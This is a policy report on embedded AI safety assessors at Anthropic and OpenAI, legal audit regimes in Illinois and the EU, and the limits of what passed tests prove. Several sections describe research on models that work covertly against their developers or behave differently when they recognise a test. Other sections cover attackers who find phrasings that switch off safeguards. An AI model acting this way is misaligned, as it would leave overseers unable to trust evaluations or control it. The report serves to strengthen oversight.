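The six METR employees at Anthropic use roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, privileged legal material and information about model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. This makes it riskier for Anthropic to redact a finding merely because it is embarrassing, though METR would have to be willing to criticise a company whose cooperation it needs.

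In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. They cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

| Assessor | Task | Access | Limits on publishing |
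|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Redaction of confidential information; special rules for what staff say |
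| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models, raw chains of thought, and selected tests and transcripts | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
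| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | The internals of models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members and decides whether to grant any further access they request. The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Those are the models that could cause the early harm Apollo describes, and the public will learn about them only if OpenAI chooses to disclose information. However, Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Any audit law could easily include the same requirement, and readers would at least know where evidence is missing.

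Apollo's terms also restrict its conversations with OpenAI staff. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts the team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR. This may well deter an engineer with a serious worry from speaking. Apollo also cannot publish information based on staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This helps prevent Apollo from publishing a casual remark that is wrong, but it gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to surprise it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

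Von Arx adds that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

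### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November study is the best example so far of what deep access can produce. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time researchers inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's longer list of the data, which includes forecasts of a future model's performance.

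METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

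Other ways of analysing the index gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. A result near 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so a sceptical reader would want to see what else persuaded METR, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its broadest conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions removed METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks, which a forecaster would most like to check.

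The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain. If the evidence had been clear, a second team would probably have agreed with METR, and readers would lose little by taking its word. With ambiguous evidence, a second team might well disagree, but none can examine the redacted material.

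For this study, which began two months before Anthropic's October announcement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The announcement gives it a much narrower right, limited to categories such as "model architectures". This should leave more evidence in future reports, but nobody will know how much until METR publishes a full assessment under the new terms. The amount will depend largely on how broadly Anthropic interprets those categories.

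METR's companion review of Anthropic's August risk report shows that an assessor's access can improve public information without revealing any secret. Anthropic stated publicly that the speed-up was below two. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic had some basis for its wording, since in the private version of the report it judged its central estimate more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the figure was to two, which mattered because METR thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

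### What the law lets an assessor see

Illinois will give auditors a legal right to evidence, which METR does not have at Anthropic or OpenAI. Under SB 315, the auditor gets access to the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, a phrase developers and auditors are bound to disagree about. An auditor checking that a company ran a promised safety test clearly needs the results. It is debatable whether the auditor also needs the engineers' messages about the test, though these might show that the engineers stopped it early because the results looked bad.

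The act also allows limits on note-taking and copying, so an auditor may have to read the most sensitive files on the developer's premises and leave without a copy. This protects secrets but weakens the audit, because auditors normally keep the evidence behind their conclusions so that someone else can review the work later. If the evidence stays with the developer, a reviewer depends on the developer to produce the same files, unchanged, perhaps years later. Keeping a sealed copy on the developer's premises and giving the auditor its digital fingerprint would solve most of this problem. The public will see only a redacted version of the audit report.

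Annex VII of the EU AI Act sets out a notified body's access in more detail. The body begins with the provider's technical documentation. Where relevant, it also gets full access to the data the provider used to train and test the system, but only as far as its task requires. It can demand further evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It may also visit the premises where the provider develops the system.

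A notified body may request access to the model itself only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking conformity and found them insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request. Trade secret laws still apply. Leaving model access until last is reasonable for a face-recognition system, because a laboratory can measure its errors without opening up the model. It is less suitable where the danger is behaviour that the documentation does not mention, because the body may never find a reason to ask for more.

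Annex VII is also weaker than SB 315 on publication. The notified body sends its reasoned decision to the provider, and the Act does not require anyone to publish it. Someone a certified system mistakes for a shoplifter may learn that the certificate exists but not why the notified body granted it. The Illinois report will at least give the public some account of the audit, even if the developer removes much of it.

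### Why developers hold information back

Some secrecy is justified, both to protect trade secrets, such as the compute and training details Anthropic mentions, and to prevent misuse. A report that described exactly how an assessor got a model to help with a biological weapon would help anyone trying to build one. Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief could run the model without the company's safeguards and nobody could take the weights back.

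The best protection against theft is to let assessors work on the developer's premises and equipment, so that the weights never leave. OpenAI is doing this for Transluce, which gets on-site devices and a temporary workspace. Promises of confidentiality are a weaker protection. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and limits the most sensitive details about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A nonprofit that holds several developers' secrets is still an attractive target, and developers are right to worry about what it stores on its own computers.

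Secure premises don't protect secrets in a published report. Anthropic said it redacted METR's study because the evidence could speed up other developers. That is a stronger reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because a faster race could make everyone less safe. But the redaction also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, since the same information is valuable to its competitors. Readers can't tell which reason mattered more, and neither would justify hiding the evidence from a regulator.

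Tiered reports can meet most of these concerns. The public reads the conclusions and the harmless evidence, and a smaller group reads everything. At OpenAI, this group will include the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. This is useful, but the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment. A regulator should also get the unredacted copy, and should be able to compare it with the public version and order the company to restore anything it removed without good reason. Apollo's agreement already bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but nobody outside the arrangement can currently check whether OpenAI complies.

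Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic in the case of METR's Anthropic study. A subpoena could work once, but would work poorly as a routine measure. Legislators may leak, and few of them have staff who could interpret a forecast of a model's training metrics. Giving the full report to a specialised agency with a legal duty of secrecy would be safer, if the agency can hire people who understand it.

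Developers also ask for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. OpenAI's principles for assessors include this, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Whether a delay is reasonable depends on the finding. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which malicious people could exploit and which have a specific technical fix, from behavioural flaws, which make a system unreliable or harm its users' wellbeing. If an assessor finds a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards, publishing it before the developer has fixed the problem would help attackers. But if a chatbot encourages users' delusions, publishing early would warn families and give attackers little help. In both cases the agreement should set a deadline, or the developer could delay publication until users have moved to a newer model.

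### Access that a company can withdraw

A developer that grants access voluntarily can refuse to renew it, which can affect an assessor's work even if the developer never threatens to do so. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and a fuller assessment is due to follow in early 2027 on terms not yet settled. Transluce will therefore probably be writing up its findings while it negotiates with OpenAI for broader access. It may still be completely frank, but readers can't be sure that the negotiations had no effect.

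In METR's pilot with four companies early in 2026, participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR acknowledged that its reliance on good relations had shaped the process. The pilot also included a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company drop out without METR announcing it. This option makes nervous companies easier to recruit. But if one left because the results looked bad, the report would cover only the remaining companies, and readers would draw too favourable a conclusion about the industry.

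Anthropic compares its METR team to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Those examiners have legal authority, so a bank can't remove them for asking unwelcome questions, but they report mostly in confidence to the regulator. METR publishes its findings but can't compel Anthropic to do anything. An AI law could give assessors both legal authority and the freedom to publish.

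Researchers who test models without an invitation need a different kind of protection. A legal safe harbour would stop a company from closing their accounts or suing them for breaking its terms of service, as long as they acted in good faith, avoided harm to users and reported dangerous flaws responsibly. Existing protection is limited. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking statute, but the policy does not stop companies from suing, and testing a chatbot for racial bias may not count as security research. A safe harbour would mainly increase testing of released products and would not give anyone access to weights, logs or staff.

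A legal duty to admit assessors for a fixed period would help those working inside a company more than a ban on retaliation. Such a ban would be hard to enforce because a developer could always say that a project had ended naturally. With a fixed term of, say, two years, the developer would have to show a good reason for removing an assessor early, such as a leak, and a regulator could hear the dispute. The developer should be able to suspend access immediately while the regulator decides, since an assessor who is careless with model weights could do irreversible damage.

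The law can also attach consequences to refusing an assessor access. In the EU, a notified body can refuse to certify a biometric system it could not examine properly, so a provider that needs the certificate to sell its system has a strong reason to show the body what it asks for. An Illinois auditor should be able to state in its report that the developer withheld necessary materials, and the state should treat the withholding as a possible violation. OpenAI's assessors can publish a similar complaint today, but OpenAI would face only bad publicity.

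## How much does a passed assessment prove?

A passed assessment usually shows only that the company followed its own procedures, or that the AI system passed certain tests on a certain date. People often take it as proof that the system is safe, but current methods can seldom prove safety in use.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers medical questions, and promises that two doctors will review each version before release. An auditor who finds the signed reviews can say that the company kept its promise, and a testing firm that gets acceptable answers to 500 questions can say that the chatbot passed. Neither finding proves that the chatbot is safe, because the doctors may have missed something, and patients may leave out a symptom, ask in a language nobody tested or misread a correct answer. A company could also skip its promised review and still sell a harmless product.

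### What an Illinois audit will establish

SB 315 calls for an audit of procedures. Under Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section", mainly whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. The developer also sets the thresholds at which that framework treats a model's abilities as dangerous.

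A company's framework might call for extra safeguards only if a model helps more than half of a group of novices complete a hazardous laboratory task. If a new model helped 40% of them and the company released it without extra safeguards, the auditor would have to report that the company complied with its framework, even if most biologists found 40% alarming.

The act does not ask the auditor for an opinion on whether the thresholds are sensible or the models are safe.

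Section 10(f) comes closer to addressing safety, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor apparently has to check compliance with this clause too, since it belongs to the same section. An auditor could then check whether the evidence supports a developer's public claim that its model poses little risk. But the clause exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A clean result would mean that the company had decent grounds for its claim, but the claim could still be wrong.

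The act also covers only certain harms. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm in hundreds of separate conversations would not meet this definition. The audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state, which is in Section 15.

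The audit is still useful, because companies under commercial pressure do break promises and an auditor can often establish that they have. But even a perfect Illinois audit would not show whether the models are safe. That has to be judged from other evidence, most of which comes from tests.

### Does the test measure the danger?

A test may measure something other than what its name suggests. Multiple-choice questions about viruses measure a model's knowledge, but the danger depends on whether the model can help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The two are related, but a model might answer every question correctly and still fail to help a novice whose cell cultures keep dying. New York City's audits of hiring tools have a similar limit, because they compare selection rates between groups without checking whether the tool picks good candidates.

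Results also depend on how hard the assessor tries. Elicitation is evaluators' term for drawing out what a model can do, by rewording instructions, supplying tools, allowing more attempts or training the model further. If a model solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts, an assessor who allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 5%. A criminal who can make 50 independent attempts with the same model has a 92% chance of at least one success.

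A finding that a model has a dangerous ability is more robust than a finding that it doesn't. Once an assessor has watched a model break into a realistic network, more testing will not overturn that finding. When an assessor finds nothing, the model may lack the ability, or the assessor may have needed more time. METR's own tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which took ten business days, could have found an obvious danger but could not have ruled out one that would take skilled people months to uncover.

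A well-designed test can still cover the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company or system as if it represented the whole. The assessor may examine the flagship product while staff use a less restricted model internally. The tested version may have different filters or tools from the version customers get. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when agent software splits it into harmless-looking steps. Strong security around the public product is little help if a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded research server.

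### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected an official test. AI models can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a finding that a model showed internal signs of recognizing a test on about 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

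Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they mentioned a possible test. The comparison does not prove that recognition caused the caution, because the most obviously hazardous episodes may also look most like tests. In one episode, the model wrote that the "correct" behaviour might be to refuse, but it still poured the liquid.

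Experiments that manipulate models' recognition of being tested provide stronger evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several of them. When researchers added or removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions changed. In another experiment, researchers altered models' internal activity, and the effects differed in size and direction between models. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do.

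A test can make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it would be in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave worse in a test because it has detected that it is in a simulation, where its actions will have no consequences. An assessor therefore cannot correct for the error by assuming that real behaviour will be a bit worse than the score suggests.

Discarding every transcript in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem, because *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that such remarks show only a minimum level of awareness. OpenAI found that training its models against scheming made them act covertly less often but also made them more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. Assessors with access to a model's internals can suppress the signs of recognition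 and see whether its behaviour changes, which is one of the better reasons to grant that access.

Assessors should sometimes decline to give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. Financial auditors formally issue a disclaimer of opinion when they can't get enough evidence. AI rules should allow assessors to do the same and should not let a company describe the outcome as a pass.

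### What 300 clean trials show

Even a model that behaves the same in tests and in use can fail too rarely for a test to catch. Suppose an assessor runs 300 independent trials, drawn from the kinds of request customers make, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.0099. The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean trials, gives nearly the same answer.

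If people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate below 1% still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number could be much lower, or zero, and 300 trials are too few to tell. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 74% chance of passing the test, and would then fail about 1,000 times a day.

| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures still possible per day at one million uses |
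|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 1 |

Ten thousand failures might be tolerable if they are clumsy summaries of news articles, but not if they are wrong drug doses. For drug doses, the assessor would need far more trials or some other kind of evidence, such as confirmation that a separate program blocks any dose above a safe limit.

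The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If an assessor writes 30 scenarios and runs each ten times, and the model always responds to a given scenario in the same way, the 300 runs count as only 30 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 9.5%, almost ten times the figure a reader would get by treating all 300 runs as independent.

Repeated testing can also make a pass misleading. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the developer can run the test 14 times and publish the best result, that chance rises to about half. The developer can legitimately fix a fault between runs, but the next run needs new questions, or the developer may have fixed only the cases in the test. An assessor should therefore report every run and what changed between them.

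### Why attackers break the calculation

The arithmetic works for accidents because customers don't look for requests that make the system fail. An attacker does, and can use each refusal to improve the next attempt. Suppose a safeguard fails for one phrasing in a million. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly miss it. An attacker with an automated search might find it in a week and publish it, and anyone who used it could then get past the safeguard almost every time.

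A system's failure rate under attack depends on who is attacking and what they know, so it doesn't measure the system's resistance alone. If a system resists 300 known attacks, the assessor has learned only that it resists those 300. The assessor would learn little about attacks nobody has thought of from testing thousands more known ones.

A more useful report would state how many people tried to break the safeguard, what skills and access they had, how long they spent and how far they got. If three experts try for a month and fail, that is better evidence that the safeguard works than the failure of 10,000 copied prompts, though a better-funded group might still succeed.

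A model that misbehaves only when it detects no sign of being checked would make the calculated limit on failures unreliable for a similar reason. Its failures would mostly fall outside the sample, so more trials that look like tests would lower the limit without making the system any safer.

### How long a result lasts

A result also goes out of date when the system or its surroundings change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A shop's AI agent might pass its tests when it can only look up orders. If the shop later lets it issue refunds, an error that used to produce a wrong sentence can cost money. A system can become riskier even if its code stays the same, because people start using it for something new or somebody invents a new attack.

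The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after some of these changes, which it calls substantial modifications. These are unplanned changes that affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose. If a notified body certified the system, the provider must tell that body about any change it intends to make that could affect compliance or purpose, and the body decides whether a new assessment is needed. Providers that assess their own systems decide this for themselves.

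Only a change to the system or its purpose triggers the rule, so a new way of attacking an unchanged system doesn't. Providers must monitor their systems after sale and correct those that no longer comply, which partly fills this gap. But a certificate can remain valid for years while the test results behind it become less informative.

Illinois requires annual audits. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so an audit report may describe models that the company has already replaced. This matters less for an audit of procedures than for a test of a model, because how a company makes release decisions usually changes more slowly than its products. But a developer may revise its framework during the year, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The auditor may then have to judge releases from the same year against different versions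 of the framework.

The transparency reports that developers publish between audits are more current. However, the framework describes how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to require a report, so the developer has a large say in when one is due. No outsider has to check the report before the model is released, and an auditor might discover months later that it was wrong.

Commercial certification schemes retest more often. Certificates under AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's (AIUC) standard for AI agents, last 12 months, but according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a software vendor's guide, they stay valid only with technical testing at least every three months. Schellman, which audits companies against the standard, says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists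 what outside testers look for each quarter, including bias, deception, high-risk advice and answers outside the agent's intended scope.

In October 2026 AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint offering. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a type of report in which an accountant examines how a service company protects its customers' data. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the scheme is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027. It has no track record yet, so nobody can say how often a quarterly test will lead to a company losing its certificate.

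Quarterly tests are better than yearly ones, but three months is still arbitrary. If a vendor switches its agent to a new model the day after a test, customers could rely on the old result for almost three months. Brundage and colleagues propose matching each check to how quickly its subject changes. An assessor would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major training run, release or serious incident when it happens, and monitor the behaviour of live systems automatically. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them stopped being true. This is a better rule than any fixed interval, provided the assessor finds out about the changes. Otherwise, a company could alter a filter without telling the assessor and keep a certificate that should have lapsed.

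### Four levels of assurance

The same proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits of frontier developers by how much confidence the findings justify. The levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the quality of the company, so an audit with a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

**AAL-1, limited assurance**, is a short audit of one system. The assessor can query several versions of the model, read its chains of thought, switch some filters on and off, and see a limited amount of internal information. The assessor also tests for dangerous abilities, makes some attempts to break the safeguards, reviews documents, and interviews key staff about governance. This can expose obvious dangers and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. But the assessor largely takes the company's word for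 anything outside this access, and by the proposal's own account, some other professions would not call such work an audit.

**AAL-2, moderate assurance**, covers one or more systems and the company's broader practices. The assessor gets partial access to the workings of key systems, sees samples of training logs, records of how the company used its computing power and full safety arguments, and can speak to staff from several departments. It reruns a sample of the company's tests, investigates whether models have hidden abilities, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. The assessor can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but must still assume that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

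**AAL-3, high assurance**, requires full access to all models and the authority to examine any system, process or decision. Monitoring continues throughout the engagement, and the assessor reviews major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit. An audit like this should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but someone who expected very sophisticated deception still would not rely on it when the stakes were extreme.

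**AAL-4, very high assurance**, would work even against a developer determined to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would make surprise inspections, check the hardware for tampering and use cryptographic records of what the computers had done. The proposal compares this to verifying an arms control treaty, and suggests the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

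| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When it might be feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

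In January 2026 the proposal described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's autumn study at Anthropic has since gone beyond AAL-1 in some respects, because its access to internal data and staff resembled AAL-2. But METR studied the pace of the company's research and did not test its safety practices as a whole. So no published assessment has clearly reached AAL-2, although the team now embedded at Anthropic might produce one. That team would be well short of AAL-3, because it cannot compel the company to show it anything.

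The costs are small for a frontier developer. Auditing four major releases a year at AAL-1 would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. Skilled people, access and tested methods are harder to obtain than money, particularly for AAL-4, which relies on hardware checks that nobody has yet used on this scale.

SB 315 does not mention these levels. An Illinois audit could resemble AAL-2 in its access to documents and staff but include no new tests of a model. Calling it "moderate assurance" would therefore confuse readers unless the auditor also said what the assurance was about.

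### Is a weak pass worse than none?

Critics argue that weak assessments can do harm by making people less careful. A hospital that would have tested a chatbot itself may skip the testing when it sees a certificate, and a regulator may inspect another company instead. If the assessor looked only for obvious faults, the assessment has replaced better checks.

Accounting has a recent example of assessments becoming routine. The body that oversees peer review at the AICPA has told reviewers to watch for SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Such work violates professional standards, but a customer who sees only one report can't tell that another company got the same one. This is an awkward precedent for a new AI certificate that builds on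 SOC 2, especially since its sponsors call it the first "comprehensive" review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

Weak assessments can still be useful, because a narrow finding can answer a narrow question. A bank that wants an assistant to summarise internal memos may only need to know whether outsiders can trick it into revealing customer data. A recent, competent test of that weakness is useful to the bank even if nobody knows whether the underlying model could help design a weapon. Weak assessments also catch companies whose systems have serious faults. If a few weeks of testing reveal such a fault, it hardly matters that the assessor would have missed a subtler one.

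However, the public may never hear about those faults. Assessors commonly let a company fix problems before publishing their report, which improves the product but means that most published reports are favourable. Readers could judge a pass much more accurately if the report also described what the assessor originally found and how the company responded.

Some proposals are meant to make narrow findings harder to misread. *The Evaluation Differential* recommends an audit procedure that ends in a claim restricted to what the evidence supports, instead of a general score. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, AIUC recommends that assurance of high-risk AI lead to a documented conclusion about a specific deployment, updated as appropriate. For example, an assessor might report that version 4 of a customer-service agent,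 with access to order records but not payments, revealed no private data in 3,000 varied trials in March, and that this finding lapses if the company changes the model or the agent's permissions.

The defence is stronger than the criticism as long as such conditions stay attached to the result. The conditions are easily lost, because a buyer sees only a badge and a journalist has room for one sentence. Assessors can help prevent this by stating the limits in the same sentence as the conclusion, so that a company would have to cut the sentence to remove them, and by forbidding clients to use the assessor's name without the full conclusion.

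In Illinois, the risk of overstating what an audit proves is greatest in the summary. The auditor writes the report, but the developer writes the "high-level summary of the audit findings" that it must publish alongside, and most people will probably read only the summary. A company that had complied with a lenient framework might be tempted to announce that independent auditors had confirmed its models were safe. The act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could make that announcement illegal, unless the company could show that it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. An early case against an exaggerated summary would give developers a strong reason to keep later summaries accurate.

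## What does conformity with fundamental rights require?

An AI system conforms with fundamental rights if its effects on people's rights are lawful and justified, given who is using it, on whom and for what purpose. No test score can establish this. The EU AI Act instead gives providers and deployers duties that an assessor can check, such as looking for bias in training data. But it does not define how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, and for most of the systems concerned the provider decides this itself.

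### Why rights have no pass mark

EU rules generally require a boiler to be tested to at least 1.43 times the highest pressure its manufacturer allows, and a boiler that bursts fails the test regardless of who was going to buy it.

A few rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights are absolute, including the bans on torture and slavery, but Article 52(1) lets public authorities limit most of the others. Any limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and either serve a recognised public interest or protect other people's rights. It must also be proportionate, which means that it can achieve its aim, that no milder measure would do so equally well, and that the burden on people is not excessive compared with the benefit.

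The result of a proportionality test depends heavily on purpose and context. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå because a school had used face recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The authority applied data protection law, which has its own proportionality test, and found that the school could have taken attendance in less intrusive ways. More accurate cameras would not have changed this finding. Using the same cameras at the entrance to a nuclear power station might well be lawful.

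A high error rate doesn't settle whether a system conforms with fundamental rights either. In 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, examined the law under which governments screen air passengers' records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Human reviewers had found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The Court still upheld the law, but interpreted it narrowly and required that a person review every match.

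The Charter's test is awkward to apply to companies. The Charter mainly binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, although the Court has applied some Charter rights between private parties. A retailer that rejects a job applicant is not passing a law that limits rights. Its duties come mostly from other legislation, such as the directives against discrimination and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which have their own tests of justification.

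The AI Act nevertheless requires private providers to manage risks to fundamental rights in general. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), interprets such a risk broadly, as any potential interference with a right. It adds that companies can assess these risks, but only courts can decide whether somebody has violated a right. So a company can complete every assessment the Act requires and still lose a discrimination case.

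### How the AI Act turns rights into duties

In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act*, 2026), the legal scholar Marion Ho-Dac describes the Act's "dual rationale". The Act is part of EU product safety policy, and protecting fundamental rights is also one of its primary objectives. Its drafters used product safety methods for both aims, adding rights to a risk management procedure that engineers already knew from machines and medical devices.

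Article 9 sets out that procedure. The provider of a high-risk system must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, and take measures against them. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds it has set beforehand. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define what makes a risk to a right acceptable, and in practice the provider makes that judgment.

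The risk from a boiler is acceptable, roughly, if accidents are unlikely enough given how severe they would be. This test doesn't work well for rights. A system that wrongly refuses housing benefit to one eligible applicant in 1,000 may look acceptable on average, but a family that loses its home as a result still has a claim of its own, even though the other 999 were paid. A system can also interfere with rights while working perfectly, as the school's cameras did, and a provider that counts only malfunctions as risks will miss this.

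In a newsletter, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) describes a draft risk management standard for the Act that covers fundamental rights and offers methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve "an acceptable level of risk". Such methods could make providers' reasoning easier to compare, but somebody still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data sets for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An assessor can check much of this, for instance by counting the older applicants in a data set. But representative data do not guarantee a fair system. If a company seldom promoted mothers, a model trained on a complete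 and accurate record of its promotions will learn to rank mothers low.

Testing for bias can require sensitive information. A provider that wants to know whether its system disadvantages an ethnic minority has to know who belongs to that minority, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. One company in the employment sector told FRA that this creates a "paradox", because it needs the data to prove that it isn't discriminating. Another used nationality as a substitute for ethnicity, which overlooks every citizen who belongs to an ethnic minority.

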